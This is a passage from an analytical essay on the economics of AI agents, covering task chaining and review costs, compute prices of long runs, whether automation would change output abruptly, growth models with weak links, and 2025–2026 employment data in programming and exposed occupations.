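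The order of the steps also affects the cost. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, no chain lowers the cost, so people do everything, at a cost of 28. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both and the cost is 24.2. Two firms with the same mix of tasks could therefore gain from better AI at quite different times.

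There is some evidence that AI already performs tasks in chains, but the chains are very short. Demirer and colleagues combined records of what people used Claude for with lists of the tasks in 872 occupations, with each occupation's tasks put in order by a language model. The average run of neighbouring AI-performed tasks was 1.45 tasks long, which is longer than chance would produce. Within similar occupations or kinds of work, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to perform a task if it also performed the one next to it. Scattered tasks were associated with less AI use in business processes that practitioners had documented, but the association was less clear in the occupations. These are correlations, and records of chatbot use are weak evidence of what today's agents can do in a chain.

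Tasks in real workflows may be hard to chain together for reasons that success rates don't capture. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that models could easily write an email, but often didn't know what two colleagues had discussed or whether the user wanted the job being offered. A chain of tasks has to stop when the next step requires information that only a person has.

The rest of the firm may need to change as well. Telephone operators once made up more than half of the workforce of AT&T, then America's largest firm. Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took nearly a century to automate the work. Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators' work was tied to almost every other part of the business, so the firm and the technology had to adapt to each other first. Even when a chain would be cheaper, firms can take a long time to reorganise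 so that they can use it.

### Mistakes that pass the final check

Chaining tasks saves time by removing the checks between them, but those checks can prevent wasted work. In a version of Kremer's model where tasks happen in sequence, workers can spot a defective item early and stop working on it. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if his assistants had done the rest acceptably. This reason for checking is weaker with agents, because the wasted work is usually computing time rather than a master's labour.

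The larger danger is a mistake that the final check misses. Let m be the share of failures that get through and D the damage that each does. The expected cost becomes

expected cost = R + C + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mD]

For the eight-hour report, the agent needed a success rate of only 12.5%. That rises to 71% if the reviewer misses one failure in ten and each miss costs the firm $10,000. Longer runs probably raise both the miss rate (m) and the cost of each miss (D), because an early error becomes harder to spot as steps accumulate and more later work depends on it. Demirer and colleagues assume that the supervisor of a chain needs only the skill to check its last step. That would make supervision cheaper, but a supervisor who doesn't understand the middle steps is more likely to miss errors in them.

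Some mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person, do damage before any final check. Firms may therefore let agents draft for hours but still require approval before each payment or message. Unsupervised runs would then stay short in jobs that mainly involve dealing with other people.

### What long runs cost to compute

Demirer and colleagues treat running the AI as free, as it is for a firm with a flat subscription, but long runs are not free at list prices. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents working through a text command line, estimated an average of $48 and 94 minutes of model time per task. The first version (2026), released in July, averaged about $11 and 89 minutes. The tasks and models differ, so this is not a price trend, but it does mean that running time is a poor guide to cost.

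In the October version, each solved task cost between $19 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $838 with GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most. If human work costs $60 an hour, Astra would have to replace 14 hours of it per solved task to break even, not counting the cost of checking the results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer tasks, at about a sixth of Astra's total cost. Stopping failing runs early would save money, but they are hard to identify because even runs that never solved their task kept making progress for hours.

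Spending more on computing can make an agent more reliable if the extra computing goes into keeping track of the job. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a manager and an auditor to the agent that does the work. With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, this setup raised the share of *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks fully completed from 2.8% to 8.3%. It used 3.6 times as many output tokens, but only about a fifth more per completed task. In *Beyond Memory* (2026), a system that kept an explicit record of what the agent believed raised accuracy on 103 diagnostic cases from 24% to 39%, but used five times as many tokens, or about three times as many per correct answer. Under the delegation rule, raising the chance of success on a $480 job by 15 percentage points is worth about $70, which would often cover the cost of the extra tokens.

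Letting an agent use more tokens is less promising. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's most expensive run of a coding problem generally cost twice as much as its cheapest run of the same problem, and that costlier runs were not more successful. Such unpredictable bills also make it harder for a firm to know whether a job is worth delegating.

Researchers disagree about whether costs are rising faster than the length of the tasks. Ord found moderate evidence in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising exponentially for the most capable agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, found instead that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each leading model's 50% horizon had not increased. With spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three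 months, barely slower than without the cap.

The spending cap is the more direct test of whether cost limits agents, and it suggests that growth in time horizons has not depended on ever higher spending. But that evidence comes from the kind of tasks METR uses, and Astra's $838 shows that the best model can be expensive on the hardest tasks. At more typical prices, people remain the larger expense. A $48 run costs as much as 48 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, and checking a long piece of work can easily take longer than that.

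## Whether the whole economy would change abruptly

An agency can quadruple the work each supervisor oversees without anyone outside it noticing. National output or employment would jump only if agents became dependable at a great many tasks within a short time and firms adopted them almost as quickly. Even then, the work still left to people would limit how much the automated work could add to output.

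### An estimate from the catalogue of job tasks

The most complete argument for an abrupt change came from a 2025 hackathon on the economics of transformative AI. To find out how much coherence the economy's work requires, participants went through O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and selected the tasks a person could do remotely. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how long each task would take a person, excluding waiting time. They adjusted the model and the prompt until its estimates were close enough to the ones they had made by hand for a hundred tasks.

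About 80% of the tasks came out at eight hours or less, and few at more than a week. The participants combined these durations with METR's trend at the time, in which the 50% time horizon doubled every seven months. They projected that fewer than 20% of remote tasks would be too long for agents by 2028, and almost none by 2030. They valued the automatable 80% at $3.72 trillion in the five occupation groups with the most remote work. They acknowledged that agents might also lack other abilities, so they were forecasting only when coherence would stop being an obstacle.

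Their figures for 2026 are inconsistent. They put the share of tasks within agents' reach that year at nearly 20% in one place and more than 60% in another. They also expected agents to reach a horizon of eight hours in 2026, which would imply about 80%. A one-hour horizon in March 2025, doubling every seven months, reaches eight hours in December 2026, so the 80% figure fits their method best, at least for the end of the year.

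### Testing the assumptions

The durations agree fairly well with workers' estimates. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, experienced workers estimated the time needed for 12,078 examples of O*NET tasks. The median was 2.75 hours, and a tenth took 25 hours or more. A log-normal curve through those two points puts about 73% of the tasks within eight hours, close to the hackathon's 80%. The language model's longest estimates are less reliable. For research and publication in an academic field, it gave a range of 40 hours to one year, which the participants counted as 216-fold. That ratio treats a year as 8,640 hours, or 360 days of 24 hours, so some estimates probably mix working time with calendar time.

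However, 80% of tasks is not the same as 80% of the work, because tasks differ in length. On the same curve, if people did every task equally often, tasks of eight hours or less would fill only about a seventh of their working time. The true share must be higher, because people do short tasks more often. But the $3.72 trillion estimate appears to be based on counting 80% of tasks as 80% of the value, so it is probably too large.

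A task's length also depends on how broadly it is defined. O*NET might list teaching economic theories as a single task, but that could mean giving one lecture, which takes hours, or teaching a whole course, which takes months. An agent that could give each lecture might still forget what its students had misunderstood the week before.

Task length is a doubtful measure of coherence, since agents did about as well on the long projects in the Remote Labor Index as on the short ones. According to a comment in *t14n's Shortform*, a model could work indefinitely without losing coherence and still have a METR horizon of ten minutes. Such a model would fail because the tasks were too hard for it.

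The participants also applied a trend from software to all remote work, and counted a task as automatable once agents had a 50% chance of completing it. They acknowledged both weaknesses. Software horizons have since grown faster than they assumed, which makes it possible to test their method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. By November 2026 the longest horizon was 27 hours, longer than about 90% of the durations that workers reported to Mertens and colleagues. By the hackathon's rule, agents should now have at least a 50% chance of completing about nine in ten remote tasks.

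They evidently don't. The best agent passes 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch AI would not have accepted any of the work in its October trial. If one uses the horizon for computer use instead, which is very roughly an hour, only about 28% of tasks on the curve are within reach. The choice of horizon therefore affects the estimate much more than any error in the task lengths.

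### How closely together tasks would cross the threshold

A lag for work outside software would delay a jump but not make it less abrupt. The hackathon's argument for abruptness depends on most tasks having similar lengths. But the middle 80% of the durations workers reported run from half an hour to 25 hours, a 50-fold range that takes 5.6 doublings to cover. That would take two years at METR's recent pace, or a little over three at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Even if every assumption holds, agents would take years to go from handling a tenth of tasks to handling nine-tenths, though that would still be very fast for an economy.

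Tasks differ in length, in how well AI agents handle that type of work, and in how reliably they must be done. Suppose one task is a half-hour software job that needs only a 50% chance of success, and another is a 25-hour job on ordinary desktop programs that needs 99%. The second needs a horizon 50 times longer because of its length, and about 25 times longer again because agents lag in computer use. If success falls with length as it does in METR's data, the higher reliability requirement multiplies the horizon needed by about another 200. Together these factors amount to 18 doublings, or almost six and a half years at the recent pace. The more tasks vary in these respects, the more gradually automation would arrive.

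Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this directly. They contrast "crashing waves", in which a small improvement takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, with "rising tides", in which it improves a little at everything. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) presented the results in April as a challenge to METR's picture of rapid surges. Fortune reported that AI's work was minimally sufficient on about 65% of tasks in late 2025, and that the researchers expected 80% to 95% by 2029. The July 2026 version of the study has more data and somewhat different numbers.

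The researchers built the test from the 63% of O*NET tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long. Workers with at least six months in the occupation confirmed that the examples were realistic and rated five models' answers without being told that AI had written them.

Success fell with task length only about a quarter as steeply as in METR's data, which the researchers reanalysed for comparison. Workers' errors in estimating time could have flattened the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by more than a factor of five to explain the whole difference. Roughly half of the occupational groups, including law, showed no statistically significant decline.

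The result may not hold for agents, because the test asked only for written answers of at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues themselves show that the slope can be interpreted as a measure of how many more dependent steps longer tasks contain, so a test that removes most of those steps will tend to produce a flat curve.

A flat curve also complicates the gradual view, because if length hardly matters, long and short tasks will reach any given standard at about the same time. In mid-2024 the leading models succeeded on an estimated 67% of the shortest tasks and 44% of the longest. Success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% over the next five quarters. At that rate, the longest tasks would reach any given success rate about two and a half years after the shortest. An employer who won't use AI until it succeeds 90% of the time could therefore see little change for years and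 then find most of its written work automatable within a short period, even though AI had been improving steadily.

Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 and regard these rates as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

### The work that remains

Suppose that agents did cross the threshold on many tasks at once. What happened to output would depend on the bottleneck tasks, the ones people still had to do. If a product takes 100 hours of work in fixed proportions, and 80 of those hours become free, the same 100 hours of labour can make five products instead of one. In general, when a share b of the work becomes free and people move to what is left,

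output = 1 / (1 − b)

times its former level. Automating the first 15% of the work raises output by 18%. Going from 80% to 95%, the same 15 points, quadruples it. The largest gains come last because each task removed frees people to concentrate on a smaller remainder. At 99%, output would be 100 times its original level, and removing half of the final 1% would double it again.

The formula assumes that a firm can't make up for too little of one task with more of another. Economists measure how far it can with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3. They call tasks with a σ below one "weak links", because even an infinite amount of some of them leaves total output finite. When people can move to the remaining tasks, their model implies

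output = (1 / (1 − b))^(1/(1 − σ))

for an economy that starts with people doing everything equally well. When everyone stays where they are, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ) instead. The table gives output as a multiple of its original level:

| Share of work that becomes free | Fixed proportions, people move | Fixed proportions, people stay | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.3, people stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
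| 20% | 1.25 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 20 | 1 | 72 | 3.6 |

Easier substitution (a higher σ) raises every figure in the table except those for 'fixed proportions', but whether people can move to other work makes a bigger difference. Jones and Tonetti assume that they can't, which makes some of their estimates very small. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, and making everything it does infinitely productive would raise output by 2% with a σ of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 18% with a σ of 0.3. In the table's simplified economy, the gain would be 78% if the people freed could move to other work. The result for cognitive work is also very sensitive to σ. If people can't move, the gain rises to 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

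Employment could therefore change abruptly even if output did not. In the column where people stay put and proportions are fixed, half the work becomes free, which leaves half the workers with nothing to do, and the economy produces the same amount as before. Accountants can't become electricians in a month, so a sudden advance in agents would probably look more like this case at first. The large gains in output would follow as people retrained, or as machines took over the remaining tasks.

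Wages need not fall steadily as more work is automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Workers who do the scarce remaining task can become more valuable. Jones uses this to explain why radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that pay in such a job could rise until AI does 99% of it, then collapse when AI takes over the last 1%. Pay would keep rising that long only if the last task is hard to learn. If anyone can do it, people displaced from other work will compete for it and its wage will fall much earlier.

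### The case for a gradual change

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks that even very capable AI will leave economic growth at about 2% a year. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in gross domestic product (GDP) figures and couldn't find them. He said both technologies developed and spread so slowly that their effects merged into the existing trend. The first iPhone, for example, had no app store. He expects AI's effects to be gradual too, with no single moment when a fully general worker becomes available.

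Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars is part of the reason. Around 2014, he had a perfect ride in a Waymo car and thought the technology was close. The work is still going on more than a decade later, because each further nine of reliability takes about as much effort as the one before. In call centres, which he considers one of the easiest cases, he expects AI to take about 80% of the volume at first, with each person supervising about five AIs.

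Firms also adopt new technology slowly. According to Jones, electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and AT&T needed even longer to replace its telephone operators. Distrust slows adoption further. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed some METR tasks that take people about 16 hours, but argues that such a record probably won't persuade companies to hand over control.

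Physical work would remain even if every office adopted agents. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless either the amount of the task done or the value of doing a little more of it also grows without limit. If even one essential physical task is a bottleneck and machines can't do it at all, people keep working however much computing power there is.

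Demand may also run out. The bottleneck formula assumes that buyers want more of the finished product. The bicycle maker whose advertisements become free will not order twenty times as many, and will gain little unless it can sell more bicycles. Jones notes that computers are everywhere, but their prices have fallen so fast that they still account for only a few percent of national income.

How much all this matters depends on two numbers, the share of work that AI can take over and the time that firms need to hand it over. Karpathy guesses that people could do only 10% to 20% of the economy's work from home. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, puts knowledge work at about 75% of economic value, from a rough calculation with figures supplied by Claude Sonnet. With fixed proportions and people free to move, the extra growth per year would be:

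| Share of work that becomes free | Total rise in output | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Karpathy) | 18% | 8.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 33% (Jones and Tonetti) | 50% | 22% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| 75% (Zvi) | 300% | 100% | 15% | 2.8% |

The two-year figure is about how long agents might take to become capable of most remote tasks on the most favourable assumptions, and the 50-year figure is Jones's for electricity and computers. Karpathy's forecast of unchanged growth is reasonable in the top right of the table, where AI's contribution is small enough that it would only replace that of earlier inventions as they run out. The forecast is hard to defend in the bottom row unless adoption takes decades. Zvi's main objection is similar: gradual progress and slow adoption can lengthen the process by years, but they don't show that growth will stay normal while it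 happens.

Zvi's example also shows how slow adoption can be. In October 2025 he cited a projection that Waymo would be giving about 1.5 million rides a week by the end of 2026. In November 2026 it was giving a little over half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. But unlike an agent that edits spreadsheets, a robotaxi service needs another car for every few dozen rides a day and has to satisfy a regulator in each city.

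### The case for speed

Patel replied to Karpathy that earlier inventions helped workers, whereas an AI that can replace a remote worker adds to the supply of labour. Each human accountant takes years to train, but once one AI agent can do the job, a company can run as many copies as it has chips for. Patel compared the effect to adding billions of people to the workforce, and noted that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of workers and access to existing technology. However, those places were catching up with richer ones, so they are an imperfect guide for economies already at the technological frontier.

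He also disputed that a large change needs a single dramatic invention. Growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution, but someone living in 1770 or 1870 could not have pointed to the moment it happened. On that view, the economy could change enormously within a generation without a sudden jump in any single year.

Upgrades to AI models spread faster than new machines. A firm that has already connected an agent to its files and set up a way to check the results can switch to a better model almost immediately. The slow part of adoption therefore happens while agents are still mediocre, and a later improvement reaches all these firms at once. This is probably the best reason to think the 50 years electricity took is a poor precedent, since factories couldn't install the wiring first and then receive better motors through it overnight.

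A dependable agent might also help firms adopt it. Patel observed that experienced immigrants join an economy by finding a job or starting a company, without a national plan. Agents have already arranged permits, suppliers and staff for a café, though with people on hand to help. If they could reorganise a firm's records and procedures for their own use, the lag in adoption would shorten just as they became more useful. They still couldn't change licensing laws or make a cautious manager trust them.

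Better coherence could improve AI performance on many tasks at once, because nearly every long job requires it. The Remote Labor Index offers some support. Its automation rate rose from 17.9% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2, so about 56 more of its 240 projects became acceptable with one new version. But better coherence may not have been the cause, since many of the earlier failures came from poor workmanship. The new version also didn't bring similarly large gains in every kind of work. When running a vending machine, Fable 5.2 earned less than two-thirds as much as the best model.

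Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues more generally that automation would be slow only if the hardest tasks needed far more computing power and data than the easiest ones, so that the world spent a long time building up from one to the other. If the requirements are fairly close together, the last bottlenecks disappear soon after the first tasks are automated. The uneven record of agents outside coding suggests a wide gap, but their scores on several tests rose from almost nothing to a large fraction within a year.

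### Growth models and forecasts

Jones and Tonetti have built the most detailed recent model with weak links. In it, automation helps to produce ideas, and ideas make machines better, which leads to more automation. The strength of this feedback is approximately

Φ = (g_L + x/(1 − σ)) / g

where g_L is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the rate at which tasks become automated and g is the initial growth rate. If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at a steady rate. If it is above one, growth keeps accelerating, unless some essential tasks always need people.

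When Jones and Tonetti match the model to the history of American business, Φ is about 0.95. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, Φ is about 2. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 if people are not essential to any task. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real, but it does show how the feedback keeps accelerating growth once no weak links remain.

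If people must always do 5% of tasks, making machines infinitely productive at the other 95% would raise output 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do.

These results depend on an uncertain measurement. Nobody has records of which tasks were automated in each year since 1950, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list tasks for each industry and estimate when each was automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is a preliminary draft.

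*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, uses one fixed number for how well AI can substitute for human labour, and omits rules that might reserve work for lawyers or judges. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which AI speeds up invention much less than expected because some research steps, such as physical experiments, may be hard to improve.

The resulting forecasts vary widely. At the low end, Jones and Tonetti cite two 2024 forecasts of productivity growth over ten years, one by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the other by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. At the high end, Bayesian Investor, responding to a talk by Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation much earlier than Jones does.

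| Forecast | Date or period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Next ten years | Less than 0.1 points a year added |
| Aghion and Bunel | Next ten years | 0.7 points a year added |
| Karpathy | After very capable AI | About 2% a year, as before |
| Jones and Tonetti, based on all business | 2075 | 2.5% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, based on computers | 2040 | Almost 10% a year |
| Patel | After AI can replace remote workers | Around 20% a year |
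| Bayesian Investor | 2040 | At least 30% a year |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of this disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints and AI researchers mostly don't. The evidence on agents favours the economists for the next few years. Agents still fail at a good deal of ordinary office work, and the formula gives modest gains until they can do most of it. There is much less reason to expect gradual change after that, because the formula gives the largest gains as agents take over the last of the work.

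It would be hard to predict from past growth whether an economy would eventually take off or stagnate. Using the version of their model based on all business, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates every task with one in which people must always do 3% of tasks. The first ends in explosive growth and the second in near-stagnation, but their growth rates are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

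## What employment and output records show so far

Agents have worked on software for hours at a time since 2025, so if longer runs sharply increase their economic effect, the increase should appear first in programming. The longest time horizon METR has reported rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. Programming has changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the changes began well before agents could work for hours and have so far been gradual.

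### Programming

France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), reported in March that employment in computer programming had fallen over two years in both the United States and France while the industry's value added rose. Output per worker seems to have gone up. Agents are one possible reason. Another is that software firms hired too many people during the pandemic and later found they could manage without them.

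Hiring fell more sharply. French firms gave 42% fewer permanent contracts to developers and IT engineers aged 21 to 29 in 2026 than in 2022, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The fall was smaller for older developers. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9% over about the same period, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The Canadian rate had already halved from above 5% around 2020 and 2021 before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that AI did not cause most of the decline.

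### Anthropic's pace of research

AI companies use agents for long technical work more than anyone else does. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Zvi quotes METR as finding that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

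METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make progress over the past year look faster than it was. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

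Zvi notes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress stepped up once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. When the unreleased models are included, a lasting acceleration is the better reading.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The estimate could still fit with an overall doubling in speed, because work would go about twice as fast if AI made 55% of it 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Kwa analyses how the slower parts of the work limit the gain from faster coding, though this is a personal view that some colleagues at METR dispute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that the slower part might be choosing which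 goals to pursue. Claude is much weaker at this than at carrying out a well-specified experiment, where it can match or beat skilled people.

Doubling the pace of AI research gives an AI company better agents sooner, and those agents can speed up the next round of research. Productivity gains elsewhere don't build on themselves in this way. An advertising agency that becomes twice as productive, for example, just makes twice as many advertisements. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Coding agents could therefore help make agents dependable at office work sooner, even if their direct effect on the software industry stayed modest.

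Sales of AI have also grown faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company makes up a rising share of sales. For example, if one of two companies starts with 80% of sales and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their combined sales grow 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third.

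### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists usually look for an effect beyond programming by comparing occupations whose tasks AI could do with those whose tasks it could not. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, a gap that opens after November 2022 measures AI's effect. Three large studies using this comparison reach different results.

Stanford's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed group of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees. It ranked occupations using GPT-4's ratings of how exposed each task is to AI. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) describes a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC, which had a language model assess the skills needed in more than 1,500 occupations. Statistics Canada used labour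 force surveys going back to 2006 and classified jobs by their exposure to AI and by whether AI was likely to help or replace the worker.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Employment, ages 22–25 | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Hiring rate, ages 15–29 |
| Change in more exposed jobs since 2022 | −11% | −28% | −6% (from 3.2% to 3.0%) |
| Change in less exposed jobs since 2022 | +10% | −8% | −18% (from 4.0% to 3.3%) |
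| Data end in | June 2026 | March 2026 | August 2026 |

Since 2022, the number of young Americans working in jobs more exposed to AI has fallen by 11%, while the number in less exposed jobs has risen by 10%. Relative to 2022 levels, their employment is now 19% lower in the more exposed jobs than in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so there is no sign of widespread displacement.

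The gap comes from hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs are no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Base pay has not diverged. thenote.app's *AI and the US labour market*, a summary of a European Central Bank analysis, likewise reports that employment growth has diverged between American jobs at high and low risk of substitution, but wages have not.

Interest rates now look like a weak explanation for the fall in young workers' employment, although Google economists blamed them when the first version of the Stanford study appeared in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell by 17.9 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points more after they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Education matters much more, since allowing for the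 share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points. Adding interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant. A general slump in demand for young graduates could therefore explain about half of the gap, though AI may be one cause of that slump. The losses are also concentrated in jobs where people use Claude to automate tasks, and are steadily smaller for older workers, which supports AI as an explanation.

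The timing gives little evidence of a jump. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19% in June 2026. It widened by an average of 0.47 points a month up to July 2025 and by 0.36 points a month afterward, when agents learned to work for many hours. Rounding makes the difference between those rates doubtful, but there is no sign of acceleration. Much of the gap must have opened when the best models could handle only tasks of a few minutes or, later, an hour or two, so if AI caused it, long unsupervised runs were not necessary.

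In France, firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations, compared with 6% in the least exposed. Among some 6,000 firms, the nearly 600 that used AI intensively also hired fewer young people, but their total employment did not fall by a statistically significant amount relative to the others. The researchers measured AI use only at the start of 2026, years after the hiring gap opened, so they can't say that AI caused it. French restrictions on dismissal also encourage firms to shrink by not replacing people who leave.

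In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI. Differences in the age groups studied may explain part of the disagreement. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that teenage employment in Canada has fallen sharply, mainly in shops, hotels and restaurants, while professional and technical services account for more of the weakness among people in their early twenties. Statistics Canada's figures combine everyone aged 15 to 29, so a steep fall in teenagers' shop jobs could hide a problem for new graduates. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers have had more difficulty finding jobs in highly exposed occupations, with little difference in how often people lose or leave them. But it measured the change from 2019, and tariffs, immigration and the pandemic have all affected Canadian hiring since then.

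### Film, translation and the back office

These studies would miss much of the effect on freelancers. The Stanford sample includes only full-time employees, and a drop in translation commissions would not appear in data on permanent contracts. Interpreters and translators are among the most exposed occupations in the French study, but that rating measures what AI could do, not what has happened to their earnings. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) studied Canada's cultural industries and could not separate AI's influence from older trends and other economic forces. Canadian job postings in occupations exposed to generative AI remain weaker than before the pandemic, but Indeed finds they have moved much like other postings since mid-2023.

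Even a clear fall in translation or customer service employment would be poor evidence about whether AI agents can stay coherent for hours, because a chatbot can translate a document or answer a caller in minutes. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, found that customer service employment fell among young workers but held steady or grew among older workers, as in other jobs exposed to AI.

Productivity gains in ordinary firms are still limited. Genre and Parpais (2026) of the Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms between February and April. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and 31% of the users, or about a fifth of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains and moderate job losses over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right about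 prices, customers will see little of the benefit at first.

Records from logistics are harder to interpret. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks job cuts that American employers announce. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 45,685 cuts in transportation up to November 2026, 172% more than in the same months of 2025, and 21,355 in warehousing, 77% fewer. Dependable planning agents would be unlikely to push two such closely related industries in opposite directions. Insurers, which do a lot of back-office work, announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record.

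### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger also records the reasons that employers give. They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21% of the total, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). That was 160% more than a year earlier, as 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports. Combined with the total of 112,713 up to July in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), the figures imply a very uneven year:

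| Months of 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI, average per month |
|---|---|
| January to July | 16,100 |
| August to October | 2,900 |
| November | 20,992 |

The figure rose abruptly in November, to more than 16 times October's, but agents were also improving quickly in the autumn, when the cuts attributed to them almost stopped. A single company may also explain much of the November rise. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble announced that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers in Ohio announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year before, and the consumer products industry had its highest total since at least 2012. If most of those cuts are Procter & Gamble's, the jump reflects a plan that will take years to carry out.

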